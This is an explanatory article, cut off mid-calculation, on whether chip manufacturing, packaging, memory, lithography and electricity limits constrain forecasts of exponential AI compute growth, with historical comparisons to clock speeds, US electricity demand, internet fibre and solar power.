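# Do physical limits in chips, memory and power constrain forecasts of exponential demand for AI compute?

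## What a compute forecast claims and what could limit it

AI compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Its supply has multiplied every year since at least 2022, and forecasts of AI progress often assume that this growth will continue for five years or more. For such a forecast to come true, factories have to make enough chips and memory, data centres have to find enough electricity, and customers have to pay for it all. The total supply also depends on how long installed chips stay useful. A shortage of chips, memory, electricity or customer spending could stop the growth, slow it, or only make compute more expensive.

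### Accelerators, training and inference

Most AI compute comes from accelerators, chips built for the kind of arithmetic that AI models use. The main families are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In training, accelerators run a model over large amounts of data and adjust its internal numbers until its answers improve. In inference, they run the finished model to answer requests. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and companies measure and bill AI use by the token. Demand for inference compute depends on how many tokens people want and how much arithmetic each token takes.

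### Counting compute

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Training runs are measured in total FLOP, and chip speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The highest available estimate for a training run is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Our World in Data takes this figure from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia's H100, the standard accelerator of 2023, peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. At that speed, training Astra would take about 15,000 years on one H100, or 54 days on 100,000 of them. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

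The number of chips is a poor measure of compute because newer chips are more powerful. In one quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more TPUs but twice as much computing power, according to Venkat Somala and Josh You in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

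This theoretical measure ignores the speed of a chip's memory and of its links to other chips, both of which matter a great deal for inference. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

People who build data centres instead count in gigawatts of electric power drawn by a site and its chips. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI campus at about $41 billion. OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity for three consecutive years, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* converts those figures into compute. The last column below shows the ratio between power capacity and compute.

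| End of year | OpenAI's power capacity | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | about 0.5 million |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | about 0.6 million |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | about 0.9 million |

At the 2025 ratio, one gigawatt of AI capacity equals about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, or 1.8 × 10²¹ operations per second at peak. The ratio is rough because some companies count only the power of the computing equipment, while others count the whole site, including cooling. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that the estimates for OpenAI would fall by up to 30% if the company meant the whole site. The ratio also rises as chips become more efficient, so a forecast in gigawatts understates the growth of compute. In 2025, OpenAI's power roughly tripled while its compute more than quadrupled.

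### Need, demand and installed compute

"Demand for compute" can mean three different things, and a good deal of confusion about forecasts comes from sliding between them.

Demand can mean need, the compute that someone says a goal or a trend will require. Deloitte, the consultancy, expects computational demand to grow four- to fivefold a year until 2030. OpenAI's target of a gigawatt of new capacity every week is also a statement of need. Neither figure specifies a price, so neither shows how much compute customers will buy.

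Economists use "demand" more narrowly, for the quantity that buyers would take at a stated price, and that quantity changes with the price. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the term this way and estimates that demand "at current prices" is growing roughly tenfold a year.

Installed compute is the powered-on hardware in data centres, and a forecast of it can start from building sites. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis forecast 43 gigawatts of new data centres in 2027. Brad Gerstner, of the investment firm Altimeter, called this too aggressive and expected about 25. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) replied that 40 campuses totalling more than 24 gigawatts were already at an advanced stage of construction for delivery that year, out of several hundred such sites. Both forecasts can be checked against what has been installed by the end of 2027,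 but a forecast of need can't be checked in this way.

Demand is also hard to check, because records of AI use show only the demand that installed chips could meet. Unmet demand shows up in rising prices, waiting lists and caps on use.

### New chips and chips in use

A forecast may also describe either the chips produced in a year or the total stock accumulated over time. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, gives both. In its final year, the world produces 60 million H100-equivalents, has 100 million available in total, and uses 62 gigawatts to run them. Compared with the previous year, production grows by a factor of 2.4, the stock by 2.5 and power use by 2.1. All three are growth rates of "compute", and a reader who confuses them can make large errors when projecting a few years ahead.

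The stock of AI chips and annual sales grow at the same rate only if sales have been growing at a steady rate for some time. When sales growth slows, the stock keeps climbing. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025, and that the stock had tripled during that year, so about 13 million were new. If sales stayed at 13 million in 2026, the stock would still grow by two thirds, to 33 million, and a second year of flat sales would add another 40%. If sales instead grew 2.5-fold in 2026, the stock would reach about 53 million, a 2.7-fold rise, which is close to the 2.6-fold growth Li measured.

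These totals do not subtract chips that owners have retired. This makes little difference for now, because if sales grow 2.5-fold a year, chips more than four years old make up only 1/2.5⁴, or 2.6%, of all the compute ever sold. Their share would be much larger if growth slowed.

### How fast supply has grown

A quantity that multiplies by g every year has multiplied by gᵗ after t years. Setting gᵗ equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time:

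doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln g

Compute that grows 2.5-fold a year doubles every ln 2 / ln 2.5 = 0.693 / 0.916 = 0.756 years, or about nine months. At 3.3-fold a year, it doubles every seven months. This two-month difference becomes a fourfold gap after five years, when compute has grown 98-fold at the slower rate and 391-fold at the faster one.

Both rates come from Epoch AI, which infers chip sales from company accounts, prices and analysts' reports. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The rate was roughly sixfold in 2023, when sales surged, led by Nvidia's new H100, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it is not statistically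 significant. The apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

In January 2026 Epoch AI had published the higher figure of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Its headline described this as growth in total available capacity, but the trend line tracks quarterly sales, as the October one does. The two figures therefore measure nearly the same thing, and most of the gap between them comes from the choice of period. The January trend starts in 2022 and includes the whole surge, with sales rising from about 0.09 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 0.53 million a year later. In the later part of the same data, sales grew from 0.92 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025. That is 2.6-fold a year, very close to the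 October figure. For a forecast that starts from the end of 2026, 2.5 looks like the better base rate, because the 2023 jump started from a very small industry.

A single company's compute can grow faster than the world's for a while if the company takes a larger share of the total. A forecast that applies one leading laboratory's growth rate to the whole world leaves this out. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025. In an Epoch AI illustration, the two largest developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples, so they hold about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow no faster than the total. Sustaining fourfold growth from there would require the industry to more than double its investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI itself greatly speeds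 up economic growth.

### Limits of different kinds

A hard limit is a ceiling set by physics that no amount of spending can raise. For example, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts and uses about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 8-bit operation, roughly a hundred million times that minimum. The true gap is smaller because each operation erases many bits, but the limit is still far too distant to constrain a forecast that runs to the early 2030s.

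A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits total output at a given time. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in making AI chips in 2025 were advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory on one base, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that supply an accelerator with data. Making more processors would not have produced more finished accelerators. With money and time, a bottleneck eases and another input becomes scarce. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think the shortage could move to chips because so many data centres are being built.

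Lead time is the delay between deciding to add capacity and being able to use it. Even the last stage, installing finished chips, affects how much compute is running. CoreWeave, a company that rents out accelerators, disclosed in May 2025 that it took about three months from delivery to first income; by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Epoch AI estimates that, of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the typical delay was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two.

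### The argument to test

Put together, these distinctions allow a fairly exact statement of the case against forecasts of exponential demand.

1. At current prices, the compute that buyers want grows faster than supply.
2. No route closes the gap within the forecast period, whether new factories, longer use of old chips or higher efficiency.
3. Price or rationing therefore settles the gap, and companies install less compute than the forecast said.

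Premise 1 currently has some support. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* compared its figure of tenfold annual growth in demand with 3.4-fold annual growth in supply, and in November 2026 Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* still described demand as outstripping supply. If demand and supply started level and kept growing at those rates, buyers would want almost nine times the available compute after two years. If supply grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would want sixteen times as much. Markets never show a gap that large because prices change long before it opens. Premise 1 therefore depends mostly on the condition "at current prices", and Epoch AI calls its demand figures highly uncertain.

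Premise 2 depends on the length of the forecast. Hardly anyone can add capacity within three months unless it is already on order, but the industry can build new factories within ten years. Efficiency is the hardest of the routes to judge because it has two opposing effects. Better software and smaller models narrow the gap by using less compute per token, but they also make tokens cheaper, which widens the gap again by making new uses worth paying for.

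Premise 3 applies only to forecasts of need, or of demand at a fixed price, when people read them as forecasts of what companies will install. The argument does not apply to SemiAnalysis's count of building sites, which already takes supply into account. The three premises also do not imply that growth stops, since supply that grows 2.5-fold a year for five years ends up almost a hundred times larger. If the argument is right, it does affect who gets the compute in the meantime. In that case, Epoch AI expects those who can pay to bid up the price of the most capable models, and everyday users to move to smaller and cheaper ones.

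## Past exponential growth that met real-world limits

No physical quantity can grow exponentially forever. Forecasters of AI compute have to judge whether growth will slow within five years or much later, and they can infer little about this from the growth so far.

### Why early data hide the ceiling

The logistic curve is the simplest model of growth that slows as it nears a ceiling:

N = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

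Here N is the quantity at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the midpoint, when N reaches half of K. Long before the midpoint, the term e^(−r(t − t₀)) is much larger than the 1 added to it, so the curve nearly matches the exponential E = K e^(r(t − t₀)).

The logistic curve N falls below the exponential E by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling K that N has reached. Since e^(−r(t − t₀)) equals K/E, the logistic formula becomes N = K / (1 + K/E) = KE / (K + E). The fractional gap, 1 − N/E, is therefore E / (K + E), which equals N/K. Growth that has reached 1% of its ceiling is 1% below the exponential, and the gap widens to 10% at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% at the midpoint.

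Annual sales of AI chips, for example, were about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Starting from that figure and an assumed growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the table compares unlimited growth with growth towards two arbitrary ceilings, one ten times higher than the other. All figures are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10 billion a year | Ceiling of 1 billion a year |
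|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 2026 | 33 | 32 | 31 |
| 2027 | 81 | 81 | 75 |
| 2028 | 203 | 199 | 169 |
| 2029 | 508 | 483 | 337 |
| 2030 | 1,270 | 1,127 | 559 |
| 2031 | 3,174 | 2,409 | 760 |

Sales in 2027 differ by only 7% between the two ceilings, well within the error of any current estimate. By 2031 they differ threefold. The growth rate is only slightly more useful for detecting a ceiling early. It equals r(1 − N/K), so when sales reach a tenth of the ceiling, annual growth has slowed only from 2.5-fold to about 2.3-fold. Sales then reach half the ceiling in just 2.4 years.

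The ceiling on real growth can be even harder to detect. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) constructed S-shaped curves that are perfectly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Before that point, even infinitely many error-free measurements would not show whether the ceiling was low or high. Three error-free measurements are enough to determine a logistic curve, but nobody knows in advance that growth will be logistic, and real measurements contain errors. Even for a logistic curve, *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found an extremely wide range of possible ceilings when the data stopped around the middle of the curve.

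People who fit S-curves to early data also tend to predict the slowdown too soon. In a simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues found that each later forecast put the turning point later, until the real one arrived. The review *Forecasting* (2020) describes the same bias, in which a fitted curve flattens "as early and as low" as the procedure allows. The best-known example is oil, whose world production the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, while production has kept rising.

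So fitting an exponential or an S-curve to the same past data gives only weak evidence of whether growth will continue or stop, and a forecast of a slowdown needs to identify what would cause it.

### Processor clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second, measured in gigahertz (GHz, billions per second). Shekhar Borkar of Intel found that clock speed had doubled with each generation of chips, or every two to three years, which is growth of 26% to 41% a year.

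Much of it came from Dennard scaling, named after Robert Dennard of IBM. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. Each generation reduced the transistor's length, width, capacitance and voltage to 0.7 of their previous values, and the clock could run 1/0.7 = 1.43 times faster. Power per transistor therefore fell to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49 of its old value. Its area also fell to 0.49, so a chip of the same size ran 43% faster without getting hotter. Designers gained the rest of the doubling by splitting the work into shorter steps.

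This worked only while the voltage kept falling. According to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), engineers struggled to go below about one volt, and the insulating layer inside each transistor leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink leaves each transistor using as much power as before (0.7 × 1 × 1.43 = 1.0) in half the area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation.

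Intel had been aiming for 10 GHz, AnandTech recalled when the company cancelled Tejas, its next high-speed design. In May 2004 Intel acknowledged that it had hit a "thermal wall", according to The Kurzweil Library's summary, *Intel’s Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004). By October it had dropped a 4 GHz Pentium originally due that year, according to press reports in Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004). Its fastest chip at the time ran at 3.6 GHz.

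Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* finds that Intel chips from 2004 and 2014 both ran at close to 4 GHz. If clock speeds had kept doubling every three years, they would have increased tenfold over that decade. IBM sold processors that ran above 5 GHz, so 4 GHz was not an absolute ceiling. The University of North Dakota's *The Power Wall* attributes the plateau to the practical limit on cooling mass-market processors, which depends partly on cost.

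Computing power per chip kept growing because chips gained more transistors. Between those two Intel chips, the number rose from about 125 million to 1.4 billion, and Intel used many of them to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. But *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* notes that improvements in the speed and energy efficiency of each transistor slowed dramatically. Extra cores also help only with work that can run in parallel. The arithmetic in AI models can run this way, and an H100 runs thousands of small arithmetic units at under 2 GHz, a lower clock speed than a 2004 Pentium's. A forecast made in 2000 of continued exponential growth could have held for operations per second, even though it would have failed badly for clock speed.

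### US electricity

Growth in electricity demand slowed while demand was still far below any physical limit. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that demand grew 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972, fast enough to double every ten years. From 1973 to 1982 it grew 2.6% a year, which adds 29% in ten years.

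In the early 1970s, most utilities forecast electricity demand by extending the past trend, without accounting for economic growth or price. In 1972 they overestimated the generating capacity they would build by 25% for the late 1970s and by 60% for the early 1980s. Between 1972 and 1983 they cancelled more than 100 nuclear units, after spending a total of almost $10 billion (in 1982 dollars) at 26 of the sites. They still built too much, and spare capacity, measured as the excess over peak demand, rose from about 21% in 1973 to 33% in 1982.

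*Electric Utilities*, a government paper from the 1970s, describes steady growth of 7% a year with falling prices for most of the period after the Second World War. But from 1970 to 1982 the average price rose about 4% a year after inflation, or 60% in total. New capacity also became more expensive. After inflation, a nuclear plant due for completion in the 1980s cost more than five times as much as one completed in 1971, and a coal plant about three times as much.

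Price was not the only cause. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts*, a review of the industry's forecasts from 1974 to 1983, also points to an unexpectedly weak economy. It suggests that forecasters either expected the price increases to be temporary or underestimated how strongly customers would respond to them. Utilities were also extrapolating from growth that had been slowing for some time. *Demand growth and the new normal* (Faruqui and Shultz, 2012) puts growth at nearly 10% a year in the 1950s.

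Forecasters took about ten years to adjust to slower growth in electricity demand. Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, found that the industry's projections had been too high and that it had lowered its expected growth rate every year. Figures from NREL, the US renewable energy laboratory, show the expected rate falling from 5.7% in 1977 to 2.2% in 1985. The earlier growth rate did not return, even though the real price of electricity had fallen by the early 1990s to below its level 30 years before. Efficiency measures from the 1970s had continued, and the government had set new standards for appliances.

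Forecasts had long been accurate, with no sign that they would fail. In the 1950s the United Nations used a similar growth rate to project world electricity demand. Its projection was only 7% too low for 1975 but almost 49% too high for 2000, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021).

### Internet traffic and surplus fibre

In the late 1990s, investors believed in an exponential trend that had already ended. Margherio, Henry and colleagues wrote in *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a 1998 US Commerce Department report, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. They credited the estimate to UUNET, one of the largest network operators. At that rate, traffic would grow 12.5-fold a year.

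In *Internet growth*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko tested a slightly faster version of the claim, that traffic doubled every three months. The main US internet links carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Sixteenfold growth a year would have multiplied this by almost 17 million by the end of 2000. Even with a generous estimate of 500 million users, each would have averaged 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most people then connected through modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

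The claim had once been true. Odlyzko's 2002 slides, *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, put US internet traffic at 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 and 1,500 two years later, a doubling roughly every 112 days. By the end of 2002 traffic had reached 80,000 to 140,000 terabytes a month, so it had doubled about once a year since 1996. UUNET's network grew faster, with capacity rising about sevenfold a year between 1997 and 1999, but this was one company's capacity and not the internet's traffic.

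Investors then applied the internet's supposed growth rate to all long-distance communication. At the end of 1997 the internet made up only 10% of US long-distance bandwidth and was doubling every year. Voice calls made up 45% and grew 10% a year, and private data lines made up the other 45% and grew 40%. Over four years at those rates, the total grows by a factor of

0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ = 1.6 + 0.7 + 1.7 = 4.0

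This matches Odlyzko's figure for actual demand, which grew about fourfold by the end of 2001. Over the same four years, companies increased the total length of fibre fivefold and new equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much data, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. If traffic really had doubled every 100 days, it would have grown almost 25,000-fold and exceeded even this capacity. As late as 2000, the head of the fibre company Level 3 told analysts that supply could not possibly meet demand.

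Spending on telecom equipment grew 17% a year from 1995 to 2000, then fell 24% in 2001, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002). Light Reading reported that lease prices on long-distance routes fell an average of 70% in two years. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* cites Merrill Lynch estimates that US networks were using 3% of their active capacity in 2001 and 10.7% in 2002. Fibre makers objected that these averages hid much busier periods and that most of the surplus was unconnected cable, but this affects estimates of the surplus and hardly changes how wrong the forecast was.

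In one of Odlyzko's examples, the link between the Swiss university network and the United States was badly congested in late 1998, so its operators tripled the capacity. Traffic spurted briefly and then returned to its usual growth of 88% a year. There had been much less unmet demand than one might have guessed from the congestion.

Odlyzko's arithmetic is also a useful check on Epoch AI's estimate that demand for compute at current prices is growing tenfold a year, close to the internet's growth rate in 1995 and 1996. If demand had equalled the stock of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and kept growing at that rate for five years, it would reach 2 trillion. Running that many chips at OpenAI's 2025 ratio of compute to power would take about 600 times the world's average electricity output. Demand may well be growing tenfold a year now, but it can't keep doing so for the next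 five years, even if chips become ten times more efficient.

### Solar power

People who expected a limit to solar power's growth were wrong. Epoch AI estimates that solar capacity grew 1.5-fold a year from 2001 to 2010, even though the industry ran short of polysilicon, the purified silicon in most solar panels, in the middle of that period.

Solar companies had relied heavily on polysilicon that chipmakers did not need. Subsidies, above all in Germany, pushed demand beyond that supply. Polysilicon cost roughly $30 a kilogram in the early 2000s and more than $400 on the open market by 2008. In response, panel makers cut thinner wafers, and some rivals sold panels that needed no polysilicon. Chemical companies built new plants, many of which opened just as the financial crisis and a cut in Spanish subsidies weakened demand. The price fell below $100 in 2009 and to around $20 by 2012. Memory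 chip prices have gone through similar cycles. Annual solar installations kept rising throughout the shortage, which lasted about four years.

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, made the opposite mistake to the American utilities. The main scenario in its annual *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly showed solar installations levelling off or growing slowly, but they kept climbing. World solar capacity rose from roughly 40 gigawatts in 2010 to more than 700 in 2020. The agency has replied that its scenarios follow from government policies and are not forecasts. That is a fair point about their purpose, but many readers used them as forecasts, and the scenarios also underestimated how far costs would fall.

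Solar growth slowed in percentage terms. Capacity rose from 40 gigawatts in 2010 to 700 in 2020, or about 1.33-fold a year, down from 1.5-fold earlier. Extending the earlier rate would have given a forecast of about 2,300 gigawatts for 2020, more than three times the actual capacity.

### AI compute beside earlier technologies

Epoch AI has compared the growth of AI training compute, which it put at 4-fold a year, with the peak growth of mobile phones, solar power and genome sequencing. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) gives 5-fold a year for leading language models since 2020. The table also includes the cases above and the computing power of AI chips sold.

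| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US electricity demand | 1960–1972 | 1.07-fold | 10 years |
| Processor clock speed | until about 2004 | 1.26- to 1.41-fold | 2 to 3 years |
| Solar capacity | 2001–2010 | 1.5-fold | 21 months |
| Mobile phone adoption | 1980–1987 | 2-fold | 12 months |
| US internet traffic | 1997–2002 | about 2-fold | 12 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
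| Human genome sequencing | 2008–2015 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Training compute of leading language models | since 2020 | 5-fold | 5 months |

Epoch AI concluded that AI training was growing faster than even some of the fastest technological expansions in recent history. That holds for individual training runs, which a developer can enlarge by using more of its chips or running them for longer. Solar capacity and phone adoption, however, are totals for a whole industry. The closest AI equivalent is the computing power of all chips sold, which has grown faster than phones or solar but more slowly than genome sequencing. Sequencing grew 3.3-fold a year for seven years, or more than 4,000-fold in total, which makes it the better precedent for speed. It is a weaker precedent for scale because it never needed gigawatts of electricity.

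AI looks more unusual on price. Epoch AI (2026) finds that AI prices are falling 13-fold a year, faster than those of any other transformative technology. Falling prices also supported the long growth of US electricity demand before 1970.

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which covers models released up to May 2024, found that growth in training compute among the largest models slowed around 2018 to about 4.2-fold a year. Growth may have slowed because early experiments used only a small part of the available hardware, so researchers could scale them up quickly until they needed large, purpose-built clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, and the size of the slowdown depends on how the analysis treats two unusually large game-playing systems. The pattern resembles the internet's burst of growth in 1995 and 1996 and the surge in chip sales in 2023, both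 of which started from a small base and ended within about two years.

### What decided the outcome

Of these cases, only clock speed reached a physical limit, and that limit applied to only one way of getting more computation. Much of the work could run in parallel instead. For AI compute, a limit on any single component, such as the size of a transistor, would therefore matter less than a limit on every practical way of adding operations.

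High electricity prices reduced demand, while high prices for polysilicon, the raw material for most solar panels, attracted new supply. This was mainly because new polysilicon plants could make a profit far below the peak price, whereas each new generation of power plants cost more than the last. High prices for AI chips should therefore lead to rapid expansion if new factories can produce at close to today's costs, and to slower growth in demand if they can't. In fibre, companies had already spent the money by the time prices fell and they could see they had built too much.

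Long lead times are also riskier when growth is fast. A utility that expected demand to grow 7.1% a year and needed ten years to build a plant had to plan for demand to double. A chip supplier that expects demand to grow 2.5-fold a year and needs three years to build a factory has to plan for almost 16 times the current demand. If demand instead grows 1.5-fold a year, it reaches only 3.4 times its starting level, and most of the new capacity has no customers. A cautious supplier will build less than the trend implies, which can slow the growth of compute.

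These four cases can't show how often exponential growth meets a limit. All four are famous because somebody made a large, expensive mistake, and people rarely write histories of shortages that ended quietly. Another selection could easily have included four failed predictions of limits, or none.

These cases also look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. In 1974 a utility manager could reasonably have expected the jump in energy prices to pass, and in 2007 a solar manufacturer could reasonably have feared that polysilicon would stay scarce for ten years. Neither could have worked out from the growth curve how long the constraint would last, because that depended on what new supply would cost, how long it would take to build, and how buyers would respond to the price in the meantime.

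## Making the processors: factories, packaging and lithography machines

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design the leading accelerators but order the processors in them from TSMC, a Taiwanese company. According to Epoch AI, TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced chip manufacturing. The growth of compute therefore depends heavily on how fast TSMC can add factories and its suppliers can equip them.

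### From wafer to accelerator

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer, in thousands of steps. For each patterned layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and expose it through a mask, a kind of stencil. Other machines then remove or deposit material along the pattern. A wafer made with N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre process, has about 70 of these layers. About 20 of them have details so fine that they need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, according to Dylan Patel, head of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*.

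Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV tools, and each costs $300 million to $400 million. Inside the tool, a laser hits droplets of tin until they give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Mirrors direct this light onto the wafer, one rectangle at a time. Each layer must line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres.

The rectangle measures at most 26 by 33 millimetres, which also limits the size of a single die, the piece of silicon that becomes one chip. Designers get round this limit by combining several dies through advanced packaging. TSMC's version, CoWoS, already produces packages five times as large as the rectangle. The company is developing versions nine and 14 times as large, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on its October results call.

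Once a fab is running, production is fairly quick. Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the processor dies about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships and that packaging takes place about eight weeks before. Adding capacity takes much longer. Patel estimates that a fab takes two to three years to build, compared with less than a year for a data centre. ASML assembles each EUV tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes many months. Chip designers can't easily switch to a less crowded process either. They settle most designs one to three years ahead, according to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026).

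### From a packaging shortage to a wafer shortage

In 2025, the four designers used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers, which are made into processors rather than memory. Epoch AI therefore considers packaging and HBM the year's bottlenecks. It counts 3- to 5-nanometre processes as advanced, and these produced about 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers that year.

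These shares help show where extra supply could come from, but they don't prove a shortage by themselves. Few products other than AI chips need CoWoS, so the designers' share would be high even if TSMC had capacity to spare, though TrendForce does report that CoWoS has been short since 2023. Other customers took 88% of advanced logic, so AI companies could get more processors by outbidding phone and PC makers. In packaging there was almost nobody to outbid, so TSMC had to add capacity. It expanded quickly, from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, an almost fivefold increase.

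By March 2026 the shortage had moved to N3 wafers. In the SemiAnalysis report *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) described them as one of the biggest constraints on AI compute, if not the biggest. They expected AI to take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

Both findings can be right, because most accelerators changed process between the two years. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips used processes from the 5-nanometre family. In 2026 Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 moved to N3, and Google greatly increased its orders for N3 TPUs. Many phone and PC processors had not yet moved from N3 to TSMC's newer 2-nanometre process, N2, so they and the accelerators needed the same production lines.

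The two estimates also measure different things. Epoch AI compares accelerators with all 3- to 5-nanometre wafers. Chiam and colleagues add the accompanying CPUs and networking chips, and compare the total with N3 alone. TrendForce expected 3-nanometre capacity to overtake 5- and 4-nanometre capacity by the end of 2026, so N3 is very roughly half of the total that Epoch AI used. Just under 60% of N3 is therefore about 30% of that total, not counting the Blackwell chips that Nvidia still makes on the older process. AI's share of advanced logic has risen a lot, but by less than comparing 12% with 60% suggests.

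TSMC was slow to respond. Its capital spending passed its previous peak only in 2025, more than two years after the release of ChatGPT. Patel adds that TSMC prefers to supply wafers to makers of ordinary CPUs, whose demand is steadier, before faster-growing and riskier customers. By March 2026 the company was shifting some production steps to other fabs to increase the output of its N3 lines. It could not install many more machines because it had run out of cleanroom space, the dust-free floor where chips are made. Chiam and colleagues expected this shortage of space to keep supply below demand for two years.

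Packaging was a smaller problem by then. TSMC had little reason to add CoWoS capacity beyond the wafers it could supply, and customers could use packaging firms such as Amkor, or Intel's rival technology, EMIB. TrendForce, however, expected the packaging shortage to ease only slightly by 2027, with TSMC expanding CoWoS capacity by more than 60%.

### What phone makers could give up

Phones are the next largest use of N3, at about 437,000 wafers in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculated what TSMC could make if it used some of these wafers for AI chips instead.

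| Share of phone wafers moved to AI | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | or extra TPUv7 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

Moving a quarter of the phone wafers to TPUv7s, each equal to 2.3 H100s, would add about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. That is about a tenth of the 33 million that companies would sell in 2026 if sales grew 2.5-fold. Patel estimates that one gigawatt of Rubin capacity needs 55,000 N3 wafers, so a quarter of the phone wafers would be enough for about 2 gigawatts, and all of them for about 8. The added chips would also need HBM and packaging, which are scarce.

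AI companies may get some of these wafers without outbidding anyone. Higher memory prices have made phones more expensive, and Chiam and colleagues saw signs that phone sales would fall by a low double-digit percentage in 2026, although phone companies had ordered enough chips for slight growth. Either way, this source of supply runs out quickly, because once AI takes 86% of N3, few other customers are left to displace, as with CoWoS in 2025. Further growth then has to come from new fabs or other processes.

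### The lithography ceiling

New fabs need EUV tools, and Patel expects these to become the main bottleneck by 2028 or 2029. The estimate starts from the wafers needed for one gigawatt of Rubin capacity. These are 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers, a number this high partly because HBM takes several times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory. An EUV pass means exposing one whole wafer for one layer. The N3 wafers need 20 passes each:

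55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million passes

The 5-nanometre and DRAM wafers bring the total to about 2 million, which works out at roughly five passes for each of them. Patel assumes that a tool handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

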